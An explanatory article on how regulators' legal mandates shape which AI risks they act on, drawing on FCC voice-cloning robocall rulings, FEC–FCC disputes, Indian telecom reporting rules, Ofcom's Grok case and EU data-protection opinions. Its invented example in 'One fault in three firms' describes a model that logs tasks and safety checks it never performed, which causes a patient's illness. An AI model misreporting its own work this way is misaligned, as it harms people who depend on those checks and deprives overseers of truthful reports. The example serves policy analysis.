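# How an agency's existing mandate shapes what it counts as AI risk

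## What is an agency's mandate, and how does it sort risks?

A regulatory agency is a public body that oversees one area of activity, such as medicines and medical devices for the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, or phone networks for the Telecom Regulatory Authority in India. An agency's mandate, or remit, is the tasks and powers that the law gives it, including whom it may regulate and for what purpose. Such agencies have mostly taken on artificial intelligence in addition to their older work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, India and Japan. Most of the bodies that now oversee AI in these jurisdictions existed before they took on that task.

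American agencies need authority from a statute to write rules that bind the public, bring cases against firms that break them, or decide who gets a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's rule, from a 1986 case about the federal telecommunications regulator, that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers some. Courts can set aside actions that exceed an agency's authority. Since 2024, they have also decided for themselves what an unclear statute means; before then, they had to accept an agency's reading if it was reasonable. An agency that wants to regulate a matter of great economic and political significance must also point to clear authorization from Congress. So an agency that reads an old word such as "device" broadly enough to cover an AI developer has to persuade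 a judge that this is the best reading, not just a possible one.

British law is much the same. The Government Legal Department's *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), a guide to administrative law for civil servants, explains that a public body acts unlawfully if it acts without legal power or uses a power for a purpose other than the one Parliament intended. A regulator with the power to demand documents to protect phone users could not use it to find out whether an AI model helps people build weapons.

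The same guide separates duties, which are mandatory, from powers, which the holder can choose whether to use. An agency can therefore have a power over some AI risk for years without using it. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service notes, courts generally leave the decision not to bring an enforcement case to the agency. A power alone is therefore not enough to cover a risk. A gap exists wherever no agency in a jurisdiction has both the power and the duty to act on a risk, or on some part of it.

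The agencies described so far are sector regulators, each responsible for one field, such as telecommunications, finance or medical devices. A horizontal AI law, by contrast, covers AI in every field. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. A body that enforces such a law starts with the AI system and then asks where people use it, while a sector regulator starts with its own field and deals with AI as it is used there. Data protection authorities are a slightly awkward case because their law covers every industry. But it covers only personal data, which limits their mandate much as a sector would, so it makes sense to count them with the sector regulators.

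### The model and what firms build on it

The difference between these two starting points matters more because a general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and firms can build it into many products. The legal term comes from the EU's AI Act, whose definition also mentions training on large amounts of data by self-supervision, which means people don't label the examples first.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but people disagree about where the frontier begins. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined them as highly capable models that *could* have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety severely, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon, or evading human control. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise to put into a regulation. California's Senate Bill 53, a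 2025 law on frontier AI, instead uses the computing power spent on training, with a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations. Schwab and colleagues compare a model with the state of the art, so a model can leave the frontier class when better ones appear, even if it remains just as general.

The model layer consists of the trained model and its developer, and the application layer consists of the products and services built on the model and the firms that run them. Developers often offer one model to all industries through a chatbot, an interface that other firms' software can call, or a download, so it may end up in safety-critical work that the developer never considered. The model keeps the abilities and faults it acquired in training wherever it is used, and no single application reveals all of them.

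The United Kingdom leaves AI to its existing regulators, each responsible for the applications within its remit. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, a study of this approach, credits it with several initiatives well suited to their context. But in its 2024 response to a consultation, quoted by Computer Weekly, the British government conceded that many legal frameworks and regulator remits "may not effectively mitigate" the risks of highly capable general-purpose systems, which cut across remits.

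### Four questions that every mandate answers

A risk has to pass each of four tests before an agency can act on it.

An agency's mandate limits whom it can reach. Schwab and colleagues write that a financial supervisor reaches "licensed institutions and no one else". The developer whose model a bank rents is not usually a licensed bank, and in most countries it is also a foreign company, which the government can neither license nor tax. The supervisor's mandate therefore excludes risks that begin with the developer, even if its staff understand them perfectly well.

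A trigger is the event or fact that must be present before an agency can use its powers or a firm has a duty to report. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, examined the triggers in Indian law. Telecom operators must report a security incident within six hours, but the rules define such an incident as an event that puts "telecom cyber security" at real or potential risk. The data protection act requires notice of a personal data breach. Agarwal and Nene grant that a complete network outage would also count under the country's general cybersecurity rules. But if an AI system that manages network traffic gave one group of customers slower service for months, with no intruder and no leaked record, none of the laws they examined would require anyone to report it. Laws that apply across sectors have triggers too. The EU's AI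 Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible", and slow degradation would probably not meet that threshold.

An agency sorts risks partly by which harms its law covers. Suppose that a medical device agency is testing a chatbot whose maker advertises it for diagnosis. The medical claim gives the agency power over the maker, but the agency's law concerns injury to patients. If the testers discovered that the underlying model also gives competent advice on growing a pathogen, the finding would be alarming, but it would not be an injury to a patient from a device. Agarwal and Nene give a less serious example, a network that favours customers according to the brand of their handset. That may well be unfair, but on their reading it breaches neither security nor data protection law.

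Agencies also differ in the remedies they have. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has the staff to find a serious fault, but it has no statutory mandate and tests what companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues point out that it cannot compel a developer to change a model based on its findings. Sector regulators more often have strong remedies, but these apply to the companies that use a model rather than to its developer. An order to a bank to stop using a model protects that bank's customers but does not change the model.

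### One fault in three firms

An invented example shows how the four questions work together. A country has no AI law that applies across sectors, and four of its agencies have the mandates below, which resemble common ones but are not taken from any real statute.

| Agency | Whom it reaches | Trigger | Harms in its law | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom regulator | Licensed network operators | An outage or a security incident | Lost service, intrusion into networks | Fines, licence conditions |
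| Banking supervisor | Licensed banks | A weakness in a bank's controls | Financial crime, losses, bank failure | Orders to repair controls or drop a supplier |
| Medical device agency | Makers of medical devices | A maker's claim of a medical purpose | Injury to patients | Refusal of approval, recall |
| Data protection authority | Organisations that handle personal data | A breach or a complaint | Leaked, misused or inaccurate personal data | Orders to correct data or stop using it, fines |

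A developer abroad sells access to a general-purpose model. When the model cannot finish a step in a long task, it sometimes records the step as done. The developer's testers saw this fault before release and judged it rare.

A phone company uses the model to adjust the settings of its masts. The model logs adjustments that it never made, and call quality is poor in several districts for two months. Because there was no outage or security breach, the company doesn't have to report the problem to the telecom regulator, and the regulator records nothing.

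A bank uses an AI model to review alerts about suspicious payments, and the model marks some of them as checked and closes them without opening the customer's file. Inspectors on a routine visit sample the closed alerts, find that the checks were not done, and correctly record a weakness in the bank's controls against money laundering. The bank's engineers then reproduce the false entries using the developer's unmodified model, which shows the supervisor that the fault is in the model itself. The supervisor can order the bank to put staff back on the alerts, but it cannot compel the developer to hand over its test results, because the developer is not a bank.

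A hospital has built its own tool on the model to draft discharge letters. Each letter includes a line confirming that the new prescriptions do not clash with the patient's other drugs. Some of those checks never happened, and one patient falls ill. The developer never claimed a medical purpose for its model, and under this country's law a hospital that builds a tool for its own wards does not count as a device maker. So the device agency cannot open a case, and the hospital logs a medication error by the doctor who signed the letter. If the hospital had bought the same tool from a firm that advertised it for prescribing, the agency would have recorded a defective device and could have recalled it.

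The patient later asks for a copy of the file, finds that it lists a check nobody ran, and complains to the data protection authority. The authority records the case as one of inaccurate personal data and orders the hospital to correct the entry. The bank's files contain the same sort of error, but its customers don't know what the bank has noted about their payments, so nobody complains. Mast settings are not personal data, so they fall outside the authority's mandate. The authority could in principle also act against the developer, but only over the personal data the developer handles, which would not cover a habit of reporting unfinished work as finished.

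So the agencies have found only a weak control at a bank and an inaccurate record at a hospital. Only the banking supervisor has even a note that the model is to blame. Nobody has recorded that the same fault affected the phone company, the bank and the hospital, or that the developer knew about it before release. Nobody has asked what in the training caused it, how many other firms use the model, or whether the next version will hide its failures better.

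Real reporting rules have a similar structure. Every reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found requires a single actor to report on what it controls, and no instrument in the twenty jurisdictions they studied creates a body responsible for combining the reports. The EU fills part of this gap with a horizontal law that requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, but this still gives the office a view of only one developer at a time.

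### Reframed, out of reach, or never noticed

From the outside, the three firms' cases look alike, because in each of them nobody acts against the developer. The reasons are quite different.

Reframing means describing a new risk as an instance of a harm that the agency's law already names. The bank inspectors did this when they filed the false entries under money-laundering controls, and the data protection authority did it when it treated a fictitious drug check as an inaccurate record. Reframing is often useful because the agency already has powers over the firm, the firm already knows whom to report to, and a human reviewer will catch a missing check whatever caused it. But the old category doesn't cover the rest of the risk, in this case a model that conceals its own failures.

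An agency can also fully understand a risk and lack the power to address it. Once the bank's engineers had run their test, the supervisor understood the problem but had no power over the developer, and better training for its inspectors would not have given it that power. It would have needed either broader powers or another agency to which it could pass the finding.

The telecom regulator had the opposite problem. It had ample power over the phone company but never learned that anything was wrong. New powers would not have helped, but a broader reporting duty, covering degraded service as well as outages, might have been enough. The distinction also matters when an agency has published nothing about an AI risk. The agency may have overlooked the risk, or it may have seen it and concluded that it had no power to act, and the lack of publications alone doesn't show which.

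It is an open question whether real regulators of telephones, personal data, banks and medical devices describe AI risk in the terms of the laws that created them, as the invented agencies do. If they do, the law may be the cause, or politics, expertise and rivalry between agencies may explain more. Frontier models make the question pressing because there may be no sector agency that can act on a risk that belongs to a model rather than to any one product. It is also unclear how much of this needs fixing. Sorting risks by mandate may distort what governments see, or it may be a sensible division of labour in which each agency deals with the harms it knows and only the remainder calls for a new law, a wider reading of an old one, or a new body.

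## What do telecom and communications regulators count as AI risk?

Communications regulators license and supervise phone companies and broadcasters, and some now oversee online platforms too. Most of their law covers who may send messages, over which networks, and what recipients must tolerate. Regulators in the United States, India and the United Kingdom have therefore encountered AI used to generate voices on phone calls, control network traffic and create images on social media.

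### A cloned president and a law against nuisance calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call from what sounded like President Joe Biden. The voice asked them to "save your vote for the November election". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks and broadcasting in the United States, traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script and paid an acquaintance $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software from Eleven Labs. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls in one evening. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who knew nothing about the calls and whose political committee was urging people to write in Biden's name.

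The FCC had no law on deepfakes, so it relied on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1991 to deal with unwanted calls. Under that act, anyone who phones a mobile with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" needs the recipient's consent first, except in an emergency or where the FCC has granted an exemption. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a unanimous ruling released on 8 February, confirmed that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" in this sense. *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that callers may still use a cloned voice with the recipient's prior consent, which must be in writing for telemarketing calls. The ruling is therefore not a ban, although some news reports called it one.

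This is a fairly pure case of reframing. The commissioners recognized what was new, and their ruling describes how a cloned voice can persuade people that a relative or a trusted figure wants them to do something. But the legal test is still whether the recipient agreed to be called. If a campaign used a fake Biden voice to call people who had signed up for its recorded messages, the calls would pass that test, even though the listeners would be just as deceived. The rules also differ by type of phone. Since 1992 the FCC has let noncommercial callers play recordings to home landlines without consent, within limits, so a campaign would need a voter's permission to play the same fake voice on their mobile but not on their landline.

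The ruling also mattered less to the New Hampshire case than its timing suggests, because the Biden message was a recording and the 1991 act already covered recordings, whatever had produced the voice. The ruling makes a bigger difference for systems that generate speech and respond during the call, since nothing in such a call is prerecorded. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chairwoman, said another reason for the ruling was to let state authorities pursue the people behind AI calls and seek damages.

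In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids sending misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. Kramer broke that law by making the calls appear to come from someone else's phone number. According to the order, a violation does not depend on what the caller says, though a cloned voice may help to prove intent. The FCC also proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, for not following the agency's policies on authenticating calls, and then settled for $1 million. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the agency did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the 1991 act. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted Kramer of voter suppression.

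The FCC could act against the caller and the carrier on two possible grounds, a call without consent and a false number, and its remedies had some force. The order mentions Eleven Labs only as the source of the software. Neither statute gives the FCC authority over whether a voice-cloning tool should refuse to imitate a sitting president.

It is less clear how much regulators miss by putting AI calls in the old category. In 2020 two hoaxers, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, sent recorded calls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest. The calls didn't clone the president's voice, but the intended harm was much the same as in the call that did, and the fine of about $5.1 million came under the 1991 act. If the worry is voter suppression by phone, a law about phone calls handles the AI version about as well as the older one.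 *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, welcomed the ruling as a response to such calls but added that it was not enough to protect elections, "through no fault of the FCC".

### The category brings its exemptions with it

The FCC's decision to treat cloned voices as "artificial" also made them eligible for any exemption from the consent rule. Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked for such an exemption on 31 August 2026. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) describes a request that would let any caller use a recorded or AI-generated voice for noncommercial political calls to mobiles without first getting consent.

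The group offered to accept the limits that already apply to landline calls. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists them: at most three calls from one caller to one line in 30 days, an automated way to opt out, and a do-not-call list. The recipient could not be charged for the call. The group argued that current rules chill political speech and that AI would let campaigns reach voters in more languages. It also pointed to exemptions the FCC has granted for calls about package deliveries.

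The comparison with landlines is somewhat persuasive, because voters are no easier to fool on one kind of phone than on the other. But it could equally justify tightening the landline rule. The comparison with deliveries is weaker, because people expecting a parcel usually want to know where it is, and few people are expecting a message from a political committee.

The proposed conditions all limit annoyance, and none addresses whether the voice belongs to the person it imitates. That was the main worry of the critics interviewed in the Associated Press article *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected campaigns to target voters deceptively and thought that granting the request could weaken a major deterrent. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice,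 a law and policy institute, was concerned about live conversations in which a language model makes false promises about a candidate. The consent rule holds such calls back only because it makes mass calling difficult, so it would stop an honest campaign just as surely. If the FCC granted the request, some state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, and nobody asked it to waive the caller ID law used against Kramer.

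Comments closed on 5 October and replies on 19 October. The petition was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

### Two agencies and one political advertisement

The FCC's mandate clearly covers phone calls. Its authority over political advertising is less certain, and the agency came into conflict there with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law.

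In May 2024 Rosenworcel announced a plan to make broadcasters disclose AI in political advertisements, and in July the commissioners voted three to two to put it out for public comment. ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads* describes the proposal, under which television and radio stations would have asked advertisers whether they had used AI. If they had, the station would have announced it on air and added a notice to its online political advertising files. The rule would have applied to harmless uses of AI as well as deceptive ones, and it would not have banned any deepfakes.

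The proposal worked through the stations because the FCC has power over them. The FCC acknowledged that it had no authority over streaming, so viewers could have seen an advertisement with a label on television and then streamed the same one without a label on their phones. The FEC can regulate candidates, parties and political committees across different media, but its law is about who paid for a message, who is speaking and on whose behalf, and it has no general power over whether a video is real.

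Sean Cooksey, the Republican chairman of the Federal Election Commission, objected before the FCC had published a draft rule. In his letter (FEC, 2024), he argued that Congress had given his agency alone the power to interpret and enforce federal campaign law, including the disclaimers on political messages. He cited a 1988 decision in which a federal appeals court stopped the Postal Service from adding its own disclaimer rules for letters that ask for political donations. He also argued that a mandatory label would be compelled speech, and warned that a rule taking effect weeks before the election would cause confusion and make stations reluctant to carry political advertisements.

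The FCC relied on the Communications Act of 1934 and the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. Cooksey replied that only one provision of the 2002 act relates to the FCC, and that it merely requires the agency to compile information for the FEC. His reply overlooks section 504 of the act, which requires broadcasters to keep public records of requests to buy political airtime. That section gives the FCC a reasonable claim to authority over the part of its proposal about station files, but a weaker claim over the on-air announcement. Ellen Weintraub, the FEC's Democratic vice chair, supported the FCC and wrote that no single agency had the jurisdiction or capacity to deal with the whole issue. Brendan Carr, a Republican FCC commissioner, sided with Cooksey and called the proposal illegal.

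Neither agency adopted a new rule. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write one and instead issued an interpretation confirming that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban covers candidates and their agents who pretend to speak for an opponent, and people who raise money by falsely claiming to act for someone else. It may well not cover an independent group that fabricates a politician's statements. The FCC had not finished its proposal when Carr became chairman in January 2025, and the proposal then stalled.

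The outcome fits the idea that an agency's mandate shapes what it counts as a risk. Each agency considered the same fake video and focused on what its own law covered, which was a broadcaster's duty to disclose for one and fraud by a candidate for the other. But officials within each agency disagreed along party lines about how far that law went.

### When the obstacle is a state's AI law

Under Carr, the FCC instead asked whether state AI laws were getting in the way of wireline networks, which carry phone and internet traffic over cables. This was one question in an inquiry it opened in September 2025 into state and local rules that hold up those networks.

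The legal basis was section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996 to open local phone markets to competition. The section overrides any state or local requirement that prohibits, or effectively prohibits, a company from providing a telecommunications service. If the FCC finds such a requirement, it must set aside the part that conflicts with the section. The FCC normally regulates companies, but in this case it would be acting against state legislatures, and the harm it would be preventing is a service not being built or offered.

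The FCC has a reasonable argument for asking whether state AI rules inhibit telecom service. Phone companies use AI to route traffic and predict faults, and a state that required an audit or a human decision at each step could make a network hard to run. The FCC has long held that a state rule can count as a prohibition on service without being an outright ban if it materially inhibits service, and a federal appeals court largely upheld that approach in 2020.

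A state rule about how carriers manage traffic might fall under section 253, but a rule about dangerous AI capabilities almost certainly does not. The section protects telecommunications service, which means carrying people's messages for a fee without changing them, and a company that trains a chatbot does not do that. California's Senate Bill 53 puts duties on the developers of frontier models, and it is hard to see how their safety disclosures keep anyone from providing telecommunications service. Section 253 also leaves states free to protect consumers and public safety, as long as their rules treat competitors alike. Courts now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, so the FCC could not count on a judge to defer to a broad reading of the section.

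The agency first treated AI as a way to deceive listeners. Under a new chairman, it began treating AI as a technology that carriers need and states obstruct, although its statute had not changed.

### India: the slow network that nobody has to report

Indian telecom law approaches AI through network security. The Telecommunications Act of 2023 lets the government make rules on network cybersecurity and does not mention AI. India's general cybersecurity rules define a cyber incident broadly, but the events that organisations must report within six hours are ones such as probing of critical systems, compromise of information and unauthorised access. Separate rules for critical telecom infrastructure set the same deadline, again only for security incidents. Agarwal and Nene's example of a model that gives one group of customers slower service is hard to fit into these rules because the service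 still works. The same is true of drift, in which a model gradually gets worse as traffic patterns move away from the data it learned from, because no single event would trigger the deadline.

Agarwal and Nene list a dozen kinds of failure that involve neither an attack nor a leak of personal data. A maintenance model might overlook a hardware fault, or software might schedule a reboot at the busiest hour. After an outage, a model might restore service in the wrong order and leave critical users waiting. They also say that the anti-spam system of Bharti Airtel, a large Indian operator, could block legitimate messages.

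These are mostly things that could happen, and nobody has counted how often they do. Operators have commercial reasons not to disclose them, and public databases of AI incidents depend on volunteers and news stories, so they mostly cover social media and consumer products. Because operators have no duty to report such incidents, nobody can say how much the lack of one matters. The legal gap may be a little narrower than Agarwal and Nene suggest, because the broad definition of a cyber incident mentions events that undermine public confidence, and a lawyer might stretch that to cover a scandal about biased service. A clear rule would still be better, since an operator with six hours to decide whether to report will probably check only the list of reportable events.

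They propose widening the range of events that trigger reporting. They define a telecommunications AI incident as an event involving AI in a network or service that leads to any of several results, from disrupted service to harm to people or property. Operators would have to report high-risk failures to an existing government body in a standard format. The definition is so broad that it includes "unpredictable outcomes in automated processes", which could describe the ordinary behavior of a machine-learning system, so what operators had to report would depend almost entirely on how the rules defined high risk. Because the failure has to occur within a telecom network or service, the government would learn a lot about operators but little about a general-purpose model that was failing in banks and hospitals at the same time.

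The proposal stays within telecom, and Agarwal's job at India's Department of Telecommunications is probably relevant. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) took a broader approach when the government asked it for advice on using AI and big data in telecom. In July 2023 it recommended creating an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, a new statutory body that would oversee AI in every sector, with binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people.

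TRAI reasoned that the same technology and the same risks appear across the economy, so rules for telecoms alone would be incomplete. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the claim that mandates determine what agencies see, because TRAI's officials started from a question about telecoms and saw that the problem was bigger. Their mandate did limit what they could do about it. TRAI can make binding rules on some telecom matters, such as tariffs and quality of service, but on this kind of question it can only advise. Because advice isn't binding, an agency can give it on matters well outside its remit. India still had no AI law covering all sectors when Agarwal and Nene wrote in 2025.

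### United Kingdom: the same chatbot inside and outside the law

The United Kingdom's communications regulator, Ofcom, has a wider mandate than the other two agencies. It covers phones, broadcasting, post and, since the Online Safety Act of 2023, many online services. This makes it the telecom regulator most likely to be able to deal with chatbots.

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services where users can encounter content from other users, to search services, and to services that publish pornography. Parliament had social networks and search engines in mind, but the act also covers some chatbots. A chatbot is covered if it is part of a platform where people share what it produces, if users can build their own bots for others to talk to, or if it searches several websites or databases to answer a question. If it can generate pornography, its provider has to check users' ages. A chatbot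 that talks to one person at a time, answers from its own model and cannot produce pornography falls outside the act. Ofcom would have no case under the act if such a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm, although a forum would have duties about the same words if the teenager posted them there. Ofcom has still studied AI companions, since an agency can research products it has no power over.

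In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children and the images spread on the network. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available both within X and as a separate app and website. Ofcom could ask whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images, kept people in the United Kingdom from seeing them, removed them quickly and protected children. For a serious breach, it can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to restrict access to the service.

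Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app because of the way the act treats chatbots, although it was looking at whether xAI complied with the rules on age checks for pornography. The same request to the same model might produce an identical picture in both places, but on X other users might see it, which triggered the act's duties. The act did not directly regulate how xAI had trained the model or why the model would undress a stranger in a photograph. In practice, pressure on X could still change Grok, because both belonged to the same group of companies. This would have been harder if X had licensed its chatbot from an unrelated developer.

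Ofcom's *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026), published on 14 October, gives an update on the case alongside Ofcom's monitoring of how X handles suspected hate or terror content that users flag. X had just submitted its first quarterly report on that handling. In both, Ofcom treats the problem as content on a platform, which is what the act is about.

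The British government responded to the Grok affair by trying to change the law. A new offence, in force since February 2026, applies to people who create intimate images of adults without their consent or ask someone else to create them. In the same month the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. That would remove the difference between Grok on X and Grok in its own app, and Ofcom would no longer need a second user to be involved before it could act. Ofcom would still need illegal content, which isn't produced by a model that quietly records unfinished work as finished, or by one that a developer has so far used only inside its own company.

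## What do data protection authorities count as AI risk?

Data protection authorities enforce the law on how organisations handle information about people. Their mandate applies when an organisation processes personal data, which means doing almost anything with information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to deleting it. In the European Union, that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and every member state has an authority to enforce it.

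In the case of the sexualised Grok images, this trigger covers more than Ofcom's. A photograph of a recognisable woman is personal data, so a company whose software alters it to undress her may be processing her data even if only one user sees the result. In February 2026 Ireland's authority, the Data Protection Commission (2026), opened an inquiry into both the creation and the publication of such images on X, which it described as "containing or otherwise involving the processing of personal data". The commission would have no case unless personal data were involved, although this description hardly captures what was wrong with the images.

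### Training data brings the developer within reach

Large language models learn from text that developers copy from the web, license from other firms or collect from their own users, and this text is full of names, opinions and life stories. Copying it counts as processing, so a developer has duties under the GDPR from the day it starts gathering data, before it has a product or customers and before any accident has happened. Few sector-specific rules are triggered that early. The duties also apply to a model that the developer uses only internally. Training data affects more than privacy. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model's ability to generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning.

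An individual's rights are much harder to enforce over training data. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for a copy of all their personal data in its training sets, and later complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had no index of the people in its training data. The company could search for an exact identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of a person. It found no trace of this person's address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The commission heard nothing more from the complainant and treated the matter as settled in May 2025.

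### When does a model contain personal data?

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities agree on common interpretations of the GDPR, how the regulation applies to AI models. The EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that December. The opinion guides the authorities but leaves them to decide each case, and it covers only models trained on personal data.

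Much depends on whether the finished model is anonymous, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. A model consists of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts well. It does not store its training text as a database would, but researchers have extracted passages of that text from some models, and the EDPB concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model built to imitate one person's voice is never anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant chance of someone extracting their personal data directly or obtaining it by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident. The authority must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have the model.

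A developer can support its claim by showing that it left out sources full of personal details or used differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. It can also test the model against known attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Passing such tests proves resistance only to those attacks. An authority may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one open to the public. If the developer's documents do not show that its measures worked, the authority can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance without proving that anyone's data leaked.

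This standard is hard to meet for a model trained on a large part of the web. In July 2024, Hamburg's authority had instead argued that large language models do not store personal data. The two bodies were working from the same regulation but disagreed about whether the trigger applies to a finished model, which suggests that a mandate leaves more room for judgement than its wording implies.

### The test for training without consent

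Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Consent is hardly practical when the data comes from billions of web pages, so developers mostly rely on legitimate interest. This basis allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if the use passes a three-step test.

The developer must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. This step is relatively easy, and the EDPB gives the example of building a chatbot to assist users. Next, the developer must show that it needs the data. If it could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves no personal data, or in another less intrusive way, it fails the test. Authorities should also check whether the amount of personal data is proportionate to the purpose.

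The last step is to weigh the developer's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. This depends largely on what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who wrote on a public forum is in a different position from someone whose details a stranger posted there, and a line about AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself establish that people expect it. If the balance seems to favour the people in the data, the developer can add safeguards beyond those the law requires. It could wait between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object, offer an opt-out that needs no justification, or avoid websites whose operators ask for no automated collection.

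The harms on the other side of the balancing test extend well beyond privacy. The EDPB mentions people censoring themselves because they feel watched, discrimination in hiring, unsuitable content shown to vulnerable people, and threats to personal safety from malicious use of a model. It also says authorities may consider whether a developer has limited harmful uses such as deepfakes, phishing, disinformation and manipulative AI agents. But each harm counts in the test as a possible consequence of using personal data, and nobody has to run the test unless there is such data.

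### What unlawful training means for later use

If a developer trained a model without a legal basis, a data protection authority can fine it or order it to delete part of the dataset. If partial deletion is not possible, the authority can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or even the model, as long as the order is proportionate. That is a much stronger remedy against a developer than any the telecom regulators had.

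How a breach during training affects later use of a model depends on whether personal data remains in the model. If it does and the same developer runs the model, that breach counts against the developer when it relies on legitimate interest again. If another company deploys the model, that company should have checked where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had already found a breach. A bank that rents a model therefore has a legal reason to ask the developer how it was trained.

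If a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data but properly anonymizes the model before anyone deploys it, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the original breach should not affect later use. An authority could still punish the unlawful training. This is sensible as a privacy rule, but it means that a model can fall outside the GDPR however dangerous the other information in it may be.

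An April presentation by the EDPB (2025) listed guidelines on web scraping (the automated copying of websites) and a task force on enforcement against generative AI. Newman (2026), in *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*, reported an Irish commissioner's view that the authority can review whether developers weigh competing interests properly. Ireland matters here because many large American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

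EU data protection law may become more favourable to AI developers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to state in the GDPR that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, though developers would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, which could matter more. Information would count as personal only for organisations that can reasonably identify the person. A company that deploys a model could then argue that it isn't processing personal data, even if the GDPR fully applied to the model's developer.

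### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details. Two days later, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. Its signatories worried about lost jobs, propaganda and loss of control. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It had issued a similar order against the companion chatbot Replika less than two months earlier. OpenAI blocked Italian users, and many people took the order for a ban on a dangerous technology.

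In its order against OpenAI, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, objected that the company had not told people it was using their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on it, produced false information about people and did not check users' ages. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, set out the conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a proper notice, let people object to training on their data, add an age check and run an information campaign in the Italian media. None of the conditions required OpenAI to test what the model could do. The company met enough of them for ChatGPT to return on 28 April.

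In December 2024, after further investigation, the Garante announced a fine of €15 million. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) lists the breaches. OpenAI had reported the March bug to the Irish authority but not to the Italian one. Its privacy notice was available only in English and did not mention training. The company had no age check, and its newspaper interviews and advertisements fell short of the campaign the Garante had ordered. On training, the Garante found only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It referred the harder question, whether legitimate interest could justify the training, to Ireland, so the fine did not settle whether OpenAI was entitled to train on the public's data.

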